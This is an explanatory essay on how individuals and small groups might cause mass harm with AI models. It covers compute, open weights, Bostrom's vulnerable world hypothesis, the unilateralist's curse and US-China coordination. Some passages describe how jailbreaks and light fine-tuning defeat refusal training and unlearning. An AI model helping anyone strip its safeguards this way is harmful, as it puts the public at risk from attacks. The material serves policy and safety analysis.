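# Large-scale harm by low-resource actors using AI, and the failure of coordination

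## What does it mean for a small actor to cause large-scale harm with AI?

In AI governance, large-scale harm by low-resource actors refers to the possibility that an individual or small group could use an AI model to do damage on a scale that has usually taken the resources of a state. The standard examples are attacks on the computer systems a country depends on and the making of biological weapons. The subject overlaps with coordination among AI developers and governments. A few companies and states can in principle agree on restraint while only they can build models that would help with such attacks, but once thousands of people have the same models, that agreement leaves out most of those who could do the damage.

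There is no agreed threshold for "large-scale". *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the ways AI could lead to very bad outcomes, reserves the term "catastrophic misuse" for events on a national or global scale. Most online crime falls well below that scale, and a model can help criminals significantly without bringing anyone closer to causing a catastrophe.

A *low-resource actor* is an individual or group without the money, staff or computing power to train a leading AI model. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the category includes not only lone amateurs but also ransomware gangs with paid staff and most universities. A *large developer* is a company or state project that owns or rents enough computing power to train the most capable models.

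A *dangerous capability* is something an AI model can do that would materially help a person cause mass harm, such as finding and exploiting serious software flaws. The help has to be material because textbooks, search engines and older models already give some help. Researchers call the extra help that AI contributes *uplift*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes a similar measure for model releases called *marginal risk*, which is how much a release adds to the danger already posed by existing models and other technologies. The report notes that if each release is only slightly riskier than the one before, every release passes on this measure while the total risk still climbs.

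Many of these capabilities also have legitimate uses. According to the review, an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, which is information that both maintainers and attackers would want. The uncertainty is greater in biology. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons, but it is hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials still limits those novices.

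### Compute, weights and access

*Compute* means computing power, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Pre-training, the stage that uses the most compute, runs through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as occupying tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then refine the model in post-training, which takes a moderate amount of compute and a lot of human labour. Running the finished model takes much less compute for any one user, though newer models need more than older ones because they work through long intermediate steps before they answer.

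A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model can lose the label when more capable ones are built.

The developer that trains a model decides whether to release its weights. Under *hosted access*, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet, either by typing in a chat window or by having their own software send them through a programming interface. The developer can record those requests, refuse some of them and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight model*. Such models are often called "open source", but this is usually wrong because most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code private.

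The choice also determines who can withdraw a capability. On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals from two of its hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. One letter to one company was therefore enough to withdraw two frontier models from everyone renting them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began to return on 1 July.

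Nobody can fully withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where people publish models and code, can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved the files still has them and can post them elsewhere. The developer also cannot fix flaws in copies that people already have. It can only publish a better version and hope that they switch, whereas a company that hosts its model can fix a flaw for all customers at once.

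Developers have options between withholding a model's weights and publishing them immediately. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes the staged release of the model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first examined it in controlled settings, then a wider public got hosted access, and the weights were published last. This order makes sense because publishing the weights was the only step that nobody could reverse.

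A model's capabilities can spread even when its developer offers only hosted access. Customers keep the outputs they receive and can use them to train another model, a technique called *distillation*. Some researchers have used it to produce highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Thieves could also copy the model's weights. The developer would then be in much the same position as if it had published them, except that only the thieves would benefit at first. As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed case of such a theft.

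### Using a model, modifying one, training one

A small actor who wants to do harm with AI can use an existing model, modify one, or train a new one. These options require vastly different amounts of compute.

Using a hosted model takes only a laptop and an account. The obstacle is the developer's safeguards, but a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around them, takes almost no compute. The developer doesn't control how a downloaded model is used, but the user has to find a machine to run it on. Small open-weight models run on ordinary hardware. The largest need substantial compute and some expertise, although a user can rent the machines from a cloud company instead of buying them.

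Modifying a model usually means *fine-tuning* it, which is continuing its training briefly on a small set of new examples. Fine-tuning can strip out the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and this takes little effort. Tse and colleagues review experiments in which a small number of harmful examples was enough, and the attacker did not have to collect them because the intact model would produce them on request. Other experiments tested "unlearning", which is supposed to delete dangerous knowledge from a model. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back. These results concern abilities that were already in the weights. Teaching a model a dangerous skill that it lacks is harder and requires suitable data and people who understand the subject.

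Tse and colleagues sort the people who might cause such harm into four tiers. Ordinary users don't change a model's weights and rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can lightly fine-tune a model on a single server. Professional teams can retrain all of a model's weights and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and compute comparable to an AI developer's. Everyone below the top tier is a low-resource actor as defined above.

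Z.AI's document says that misuse of the largest open-weight models is a risk mainly from well-resourced actors, given the resources needed to run and fine-tune them. Z.AI publishes large open-weight models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and the document itself gives the best reason to discount it. A capable team can remove the safeguards once and put the result online for ordinary users to download. Those users don't need the compute to modify the model, though they still face the cost of running it.

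Training a frontier model from scratch is the only one of these activities that needs compute on the scale of a large developer. Low-resource actors can train small models, and distillation lets them imitate strong ones cheaply, but it needs a stronger model to copy from and so cannot by itself advance the frontier. In practice, what most small actors can do depends on which models they can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best proprietary one on a general index in early December 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a lag of six to seven months in computer attack and defence skills.

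### Coordination failure

A *coordination failure* occurs when parties, by each acting alone, end up with an outcome worse for all or most of them than one they could reach together. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* takes its example from ice hockey, where an opponent's stick had seriously injured the head of a player named Teddy Green. Professionals at the time knew the danger but played without helmets. Yet in secret ballots they almost always favoured a rule requiring everyone to wear one, according to the Taipei Times (2005).

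The players' incentives explain how the two attitudes fit together. A bareheaded player stays cooler, sees and hears slightly better and looks more intimidating, according to EconPort's *Hockey Helmet Rules Game*, a university teaching exercise. Let *e* be the value of that edge over an opponent in a helmet, and let *r* be the expected harm from injury when playing without one. Suppose players care more about the edge, so *e* is larger than *r*. If both players wear helmets, each gets 0. A player who alone takes the helmet off gets *e* − *r*, which is more than 0. A player who alone keeps it on gets −*e*, and would do better to take it off and get −*r*. So each player gains by going bareheaded whatever the other does. When both do, the edge cancels out and each gets −*r*, which is worse than the 0 they would get if both wore helmets.

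A helmet rule fixes this because the league knows who its players are, can see whether they are wearing helmets, and can send them off the ice. Large AI developers are in a roughly similar position because there are few of them, they are publicly known, and each might accept a burdensome precaution if its rivals had to take it too. But no one keeps a list of the individuals who have downloaded a model.

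The analogy also fails for the attacker, because hockey players who skate bareheaded would vote for the helmet rule, while a person who wants mass casualties would not vote for any rule that prevents them. When such a person succeeds, any coordination failure is among the parties who would all have preferred to stop the attack, such as developers who decided separately what to release or governments that each left others to pay for prevention.

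### Many holders or few

The dangers depend on who has the capability. It may be widely held, because the weights are public or training has become cheap, or a few large developers may hold it and be able to keep it from everyone else. A hosted model with millions of customers falls between these cases. Many people use it, but one company can still withdraw it, so for most questions about control it is like a capability held by a few developers. If its safeguards are easy to defeat, though, the danger while it stays online is closer to that of a widely held capability.

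*Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Richard Ngo, 2024) classified threats by who poses them. The short talk, based on Ngo's research at OpenAI and offered as a provocation, criticised the usual division between misuse, where people do bad things with AI, and misalignment, where AI systems do bad things of their own accord. Ngo proposed the term "misaligned coalitions" instead, for groups of humans and AIs, small or large, that try to grab power illegitimately. The term leaves open which members are in charge. People who worry about small coalitions, such as terrorist groups, are worried about decentralisation of AI, while people who worry about large ones are worried about centralisation.

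Ngo's example was biological weapons. If the feared attacker is a terrorist group, publishing model weights looks reckless. But Ngo thought it likely that militaries had built most of the worst such weapons, and a military will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes weights. Against that attacker, open models might be worth having because they help with defence. This argument depends on defenders being able to turn an open model into protection quickly enough to matter, which Ngo asserted in the talk without evidence. The definition of a coalition also has a gap, because it is based on seizing power, which someone who wants only to kill or extort may not want to do. Despite these objections, a policy that is sound against one size of actor can be harmful against another.

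Worry about large numbers of small actors is older than the current models. Asya Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a short post for the research project AI Impacts, described a future in which a very large number of people can build dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) before anyone can build a safe version. The title recalls the vulnerable world hypothesis, philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that some inventions could make civilisation's destruction the default. Bergal thought the scenario more likely if:

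- safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI;
- progress depends on software more than on compute;
- the compute available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is a more straightforward extension of existing methods than safe AGI;
- organisations cannot keep their software secret for long.

In a variant, the safe system arrives first but cannot protect people from the unsafe ones that follow.

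Bergal took this seriously because, in machine learning research at the time, large organisations made most of the advances and smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Bergal also remarked in the post that more attention seemed to go to bad incentives among a small number of actors, as in an arms race. Bergal called this an intuition and asked readers whether the class of scenarios deserved attention of its own.

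The condition about compute has held up least well, because individuals still can't afford to train a leading model. But the post assumed that small actors would have to build the dangerous system themselves. If a developer publishes the weights of a model with a dangerous capability, small actors need neither cheap training nor a leaked secret.

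## How could the spread of dangerous capabilities undermine coordination?

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the fullest argument that widely held capabilities could defeat an agreement among the powerful. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

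### Easy nukes

In his main thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, turning the physicist Leo Szilard's 1933 idea of a nuclear chain reaction into a bomb took several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to produce. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had one.

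Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the US government had banned nuclear physics, some of the dismissed researchers would have guessed the reason. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. Police could have confiscated glass and batteries, but plenty would have remained. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would then have destroyed many cities. In the milder version of the story, governments survive by using informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions, while in the harsher version order collapses.

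Even if the governments in this story agreed completely about the danger, the people with the bombs could still destroy their cities, because those people were never part of the agreement.

The hypothesis itself is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This is a description of the present world, and it has three features:

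- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially when they touch on vital security interests.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are substantially self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

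"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world economic output of more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Easy nukes would be a *type-1 vulnerability*, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would be extremely likely to devastate civilisation with it. A technology can be harder to use and still qualify if each attack does more damage. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky, low-yield bomb, but if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one success would be enough to devastate civilisation. Races among large developers belong to Bostrom's other main types, in which ordinary incentives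 lead powerful states or very large numbers of people to do the damage.

Someone who downloads an AI model, unlike someone who has a bomb, may still lack the materials or practical skill for an attack. The thought experiment therefore applies to AI only to the extent that a model provides what its user lacks.

### How the risk grows with the number of actors

Bostrom's argument relies on the number of actors being large. Suppose *N* actors have a dangerous capability, and each independently has a probability *p* of attacking in a given year. The chance that a particular actor does not attack is 1 − *p*, so the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The table shows this chance for two illustrative values of *p*.

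| Capable actors | Yearly chance of an attack if *p* is one in a million | The same if *p* is one in two million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

Halving *p* halves the risk from 1,000 actors, but with a million actors it still leaves a 39% chance of an attack each year and a 99.3% chance over ten years. For a million actors to pose the same yearly risk as 1,000, *p* would have to fall a thousandfold, to one in a billion. Persuasion, screening and the threat of punishment all work by lowering *p*, and few such measures are that effective.

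Bostrom is even more pessimistic about reducing the number of willing attackers, and estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might remove only 5% or 10% of the risk from type-1 vulnerabilities, because it is uncertain how destructive the technology would be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, Bostrom thinks it might about as easily let them kill ten million, 100 million, a billion or everyone. So the number of attackers needed for devastation could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if that number lies between the residual's old size and its new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere in the four powers of ten below the residual's present size, halving prevents roughly 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5%, of the cases that would otherwise end in devastation.

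### What the calculation assumes

Attackers copy each other, so their decisions are not independent. Bostrom expects that after one spectacular attack, many more people would see attacking as something they could do. Suppose that nobody attacks in nine years out of ten, but that in the tenth a new ideology raises *p* to one in 100,000, so that the average is still one in a million. With a million actors, the yearly chance of an attack would average about 10%, compared with 63% with a constant *p*, but there would be about ten attacks in the bad year. That could be worse than one attack in most years, because emergency services would have to deal with them together. People also act in groups, and a thousand members of a cult who obey one leader are closer to one actor than to a thousand, so counting everyone who has the capability can greatly overstate *N*.

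*p* also varies from person to person, so the risk depends on the sum of the individual probabilities. Fifty members of a violent group can add more to that sum than a million schoolteachers. The first people to have a new capability may be easier to vet than those who come later. In Bostrom's example, for some years only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use a biological technique, so screening job applicants more closely would make a real difference during that time.

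The probability can also change over time, partly in response to policy. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of it. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death. If Ćirković is right, the heavy surveillance that Bostrom considers as a remedy could create some of the attackers it was supposed to catch. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but his objection does show that the calculation cannot account for measures that lower the chance of success while making more people want to try.

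The last assumption is that anyone who wants to attack is able to. We can split *p* into the chance that a person tries and the chance that the attempt works. If one person in 10,000 would try in a given year and one attempt in 100 would succeed, *p* is one in a million. If an AI model raised the success rate to one in ten, the yearly chance of a successful attack by 100,000 such people would go from 9.5% to 63%, without the capability reaching anyone new. So uplift matters as well as spread. But multiplying the two chances assumes that skilled people are as likely to try as unskilled ones, and skilled people may well be less likely to, since they tend to have more to lose.

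As evidence that willing attackers exist, Bostrom cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and hackers who have disabled city services for ransom. He concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a city. A thought experiment cannot establish a value for *p*, and how often small actors have done serious harm with AI is a separate question.

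### Hanson's doubts about the hypothesis

When Bostrom first released the paper, the economist Robin Hanson responded in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, planes or computers, though many people in technology were then warning of this.

Hanson quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could have 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written with Bostrom and who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rose ever faster up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

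A reader replied under Hanson's post that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build. As an example, the reader claimed, without a source, that huge numbers of Soviet warheads lay unguarded after 1991. The point about cost is good, and it applies better to AI than to warheads. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, but the people who download it spend none of that. A comparison of damage per dollar of development cost would leave them out.

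Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argued that the hypothesis shouldn't be dismissed just because nothing like it has happened. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off, which was a sensible prediction without the relevant physics. Nielsen also noted that dangerous weapons usually come from a directed search by people who understand the subject, and they can find things that chance would not have turned up in billions of years. The fact that nobody has stumbled on an easy route to mass destruction is therefore weak evidence that none exists. *Personal Views Only*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a steady global rate of deaths in war need not show that defence is keeping up with offence, because the offence-defence balance is usually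 a relation between two particular states.

Given these replies, a flat historical trend cannot rule out the hypothesis, but it is also hard to see what evidence could. Nielsen accepts that the hypothesis is not empirically testable in the usual sense.

Hanson also suspected that extreme scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law. He argued that one can imagine unlikely disasters from too much governance as easily as from too little. Bostrom wrote almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance, on the grounds that they are well known, but Hanson thought that anyone looking for new benefits of governance in the far future should look for new drawbacks too. This is a fair criticism of using the hypothesis to justify drastic measures. It applies less to the narrower claim that agreements among a few large parties lose their value as capabilities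 spread, because that claim requires only attacks serious enough that the parties wanted to prevent them, not a threat to civilisation.

### Mistakes by people who mean well

The spread of dangerous capabilities can cause harm even if nobody intends it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied groups in which each member can take some action alone and each wants only the common good. In one hypothetical example, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one mentions it at a conference. In a real example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia, and it took only one of them, Thomas Austin, to decide in 1859 that a few would do little harm.

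In their model, an action has a true value *V*, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of *N* agents estimates *V* with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no greater than *x*, an agent refrains from a harmful action with probability *F*(−*V*). All of them refrain with probability *F*(−*V*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

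Suppose an action has a true value of −1, and several agents each estimate that value with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If each agent acts when their estimate is positive, a single agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and about 97% with 20. This happens even if no agent is biased or careless, because the most optimistic agent decides the outcome, and in a group of 20 that agent's estimate is usually too high.

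The formula has the same shape as the one for attackers, but the remedies differ. Threatening to punish people who think they are helping may only persuade them that they are brave. They need a reason to distrust their own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious such agents should be. If possible actions are as often good as bad, and their values are spread around zero as widely as the agents' errors in estimating them, two agents do best by acting only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four should wait for an estimate of 1. Agents can also vote, or stop and agree on rules, as American biologists did in 1974 when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following year.

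All of these remedies get harder as the number of agents grows. An agent who wants to adjust for the curse has to estimate how many others could act, and a vote requires knowing who they are. National laws can decide for everyone within a country, but then each country becomes an agent, and the most optimistic one may permit an action that the others forbid.

A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights is in roughly this position. If several companies have similar models, the one that thinks release is safest is likely to go first, and it cannot take the weights back. The comparison is imperfect because companies also care about profit, which would push them further towards release. But they also read much of the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are related, and adding a company raises the risk by less than the formula implies.

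Bostrom and colleagues admit that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply published online, emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be better remembered, and that the curse may have usefully offset a habit of deferring too much to authority. Neither side offers a count. The historical average is a poor guide to publishing model weights anyway, because it includes many reversible decisions and publication can't be reversed.

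### Agreements that one outsider can defeat

Some agreements have a *weakest-link* structure, meaning that they protect everyone only as well as the least careful party allows. Bostrom describes a biological technology with which a single malicious user could kill billions. Any state that failed to control this technology would expose the others to it, even if the state had a respectable reason, such as protecting a constitutional right to privacy. If each of 190 states independently had a 99% chance of keeping effective controls in place, the chance that all of them did so would be 0.99^190, or about 15%.

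A single developer that releases its model's weights can largely undo the restraint of all the others. If ten developers have equally dangerous models and nine withhold the weights, the tenth can still supply the whole world. By contrast, if nine out of ten suppliers of a scarce laboratory material screen their customers, a would-be attacker has to find the tenth, pay its price and get the material across a border. A partial agreement can therefore do a lot of good when it covers physical materials, but much less when it covers model weights.

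An agreement that takes effect only once everyone has joined avoids this weakness, but any single party can block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Their oldest example is the Norse myth in which the god Baldr may leave the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him, but has to stay because one giantess refuses.

### Deterrence, attribution and bargaining

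States deter each other by threatening to retaliate, which works if they can tell who attacked and if the attacker has something to lose. Members of the apocalyptic residual may not care about retaliation, and Bostrom notes that deterrence would fail against them even if all of them were certain to be caught. An extortionist who wants to live and spend the money is easier to deter. Deterrence can therefore reduce the number of attacks, but that is not enough when even one attack would be intolerable.

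Finding the attacker also gets harder. Suppose a clue always matches the culprit and matches an innocent actor one time in 1,000. If ten actors were capable of the attack and all were equally suspect, an actor who matched would be about 99% likely to be the culprit. If a million were capable, about 1,000 innocent actors would match too, and the probability would fall to about 0.1%. Investigators would then need far better evidence or another way to narrow the list.

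Confusion over who carried out an attack can damage relations between states that had nothing to do with it. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing has warned that powers that deeply mistrust each other could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. Once criminal groups are capable of a serious attack, a state that carries one out can also blame them more plausibly, making it harder for its rivals to hold it to any agreement.

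Bargaining gets harder as the number of actors grows. Five developers can meet in one room, and only ten pairs of them might need to settle a dispute. Among 1,000 actors, there are 499,500 such pairs. These actors also have no common representative, many are anonymous, and new ones keep appearing after any deal. But bargaining can fail even between two actors. Bostrom notes that the United States and the Soviet Union could have made nuclear war much less dangerous by scrapping most of their warheads. Both accepted that the threat was real, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

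### What restraint is worth to a large developer

Spread also weakens large developers' reasons to hold back. Suppose a developer would gain *B* by releasing a dangerous model and would suffer harm *H* if the capability became widely available from any source. There are *N* others who could release something equivalent, and each does so with probability *q*. If the developer holds back, the capability stays contained only if all the others hold back too, which happens with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. Holding back therefore reduces the developer's expected harm by *H*(1 − *q*)^*N*, but the developer gives up *B*.

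Let *H* be five times *B* and let *q* be 10%. With five other possible releasers, there is a 59% chance that none of them acts, so the expected harm that restraint prevents is about three times the benefit the developer gives up. With 16, the chance is 18.5%, and the expected harm prevented is slightly less than the benefit given up. The developer now has reason to release because more others could release the model, even though its opinion of the danger is the same. The others can make the same calculation. Each becomes more willing to release because it expects the rest to, which raises *q* and makes restraint less worthwhile for all of them. This is a coordination failure in the sense defined earlier, since all of them might prefer that nobody release.

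In reply to developers who say that somebody else will build a technology if they don't, Bostrom argues that their work presumably affects when it arrives, or there would be little point in doing it. Even a month's delay could matter if the danger lasts until defences are ready and each month carries a significant risk. The sum above leaves this out because it treats a release next year as no better than one today. If Barry's lag of six to seven months in cyber skills is typical, a frontier developer that withholds its weights may give defenders about half a year. Whether that justifies the drawbacks of withholding depends on how defenders use the time, but an agreement that only delays spread can still be worth having.

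### A common threat as a reason to cooperate

The threat from small actors might also bring rivals together. The United States and China compete over who has the better AI, so a limit on one side's development can help the other. But preventing a terrorist group from using either country's models would not weaken either country relative to the other, at least in principle.

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua's centre have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Participants wrote a set of four essays as part of it, and the first, Kyle Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, makes three proposals. The United States and China could agree on common safety guidelines for models, including limits on outputs that would help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks. Otherwise, malicious users can choose whichever country's models are least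 restricted, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". The governments could also share information on people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts and their apparent purpose. Finally, they could set up an emergency channel so that, if a group attacked one country and made it look like the work of the other, officials could clear up the matter before anyone retaliated.

The proposals match the problems above fairly well, since guidelines would address the weakest link and the channel would address attribution. However, the guidelines' restrictions on outputs work best on hosted models. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove the restrictions by fine-tuning, whatever the two governments agreed.

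The other participants broadly supported Chan but had some doubts. Michael O'Hanlon, on the American side, thought AI and microbiology would be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons because computers and biological laboratories don't need large, distinctive facilities that inspectors can look for. Countries have struggled to find a way to verify compliance even with the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Hanlon also doubted that such measures would be enough unless the major powers stopped preparing to use the same technologies against each other, and he ended by calling for China and Taiwan to find a workable settlement.

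Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant, wanted cooperation to begin with small, specific steps, such as matching safeguards on chemical and biological outputs, to build working-level trust through practice. Qi also argued against broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities because they could hold back poorer countries. This disagreement is more serious than the essays' polite tone suggests. Americans who see the spread itself as the danger and Chinese participants who see it as development could sign the same statement about terrorists and still disagree about nearly every measure to keep capable models away from terrorists.

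Zheng Lefeng doubted that US-China cooperation would be enough on its own. Nuclear nonproliferation restricted small groups mostly by controlling scarce materials and making each state responsible for what happened on its territory. But AI has low entry costs and is widely used in commerce, and using an existing model requires no scarce material like plutonium. Zheng still considered cooperation between the two countries necessary, and hoped it would lead to a wider agreement through the United Nations. According to the essay, the two countries share incentives on this issue because neither has to restrain its own AI development to restrict what non-state actors can get.

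Official US-China talks on AI have moved slowly. The first round, in Geneva in May 2024, had modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the round a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. More than two years then passed without another official round, as Xiao Qian (2026) complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. In May 2026 the two presidents agreed to resume talks. Before the new talks, the analyst Paul Triolo expected the two sides to agree at most on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial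 intelligence talks in September*.

The United States and China got somewhat further in 2026. Days before their September summit in Washington, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. At the summit, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The governments' statements describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still speaking of the channel as a plan. He said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain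 human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*).

This is some evidence that rivals can cooperate without trusting each other. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, a participant in the unofficial dialogue, described its basis as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". The channel is the least demanding of Chan's three ideas, though, and neither government would have to give up anything it wants. It could stop them from blaming each other for a third party's attack, but it would not make such an attack harder. That would depend more on how they treat open models and access to advanced chips, both of which Brookings lists among the issues the talks still have to address.

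## What changes when only a few large developers hold the dangerous capabilities?

When only a few large developers have a dangerous capability, an agreement among them covers nearly everyone who could misuse it. They can also move quickly. On 12 September 2026, the heads of four leading American AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But endorsing restraint is much easier than practising it, and concentrating the capability in a few companies creates other dangers.

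### Why agreement looks easier

Large developers own physical assets that others can inspect, tax, cut off or bomb. Training a leading model takes specialised chips from a handful of suppliers, housed in large buildings with high-capacity power connections. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares these chips to uranium, which let the states that secured it enforce rules and negotiate treaties.

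But inspectors would learn less from a data centre than from a uranium plant, because they could count every chip and still not know what the chips were doing. If a chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about 116 days, and the largest data centres hold many times that many chips. Most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than this, including some that advanced the frontier, according to a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, warns in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that a developer might also disguise training as the ordinary running of a finished model.

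A company's products also do not show how advanced its latest models are. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Anthropic's best released model.

Large developers also deal with each other repeatedly, which can make restraint worthwhile without a contract. Suppose a developer gains *G* in one round by skipping a precaution while its rivals take it. From then on everyone skips it, which leaves each of them worse off by *L* per round. If another round follows each one with probability *δ*, the expected future loss from cheating is *Lδ*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint is the better choice if that loss is larger than *G*, which requires *δ* to be above *G*/(*G* + *L*). When the gain is three times the per-round loss, for example, there must be more than a 75% chance of another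 round. A developer that expects the next breakthrough to settle the contest thinks *δ* is close to zero, so it has little reason to worry about what its rivals will do later.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a final round in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

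Every team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *μ* is 4, the gap in skill between two teams can be four times as large as the advantage a team gets from dropping all its precautions.

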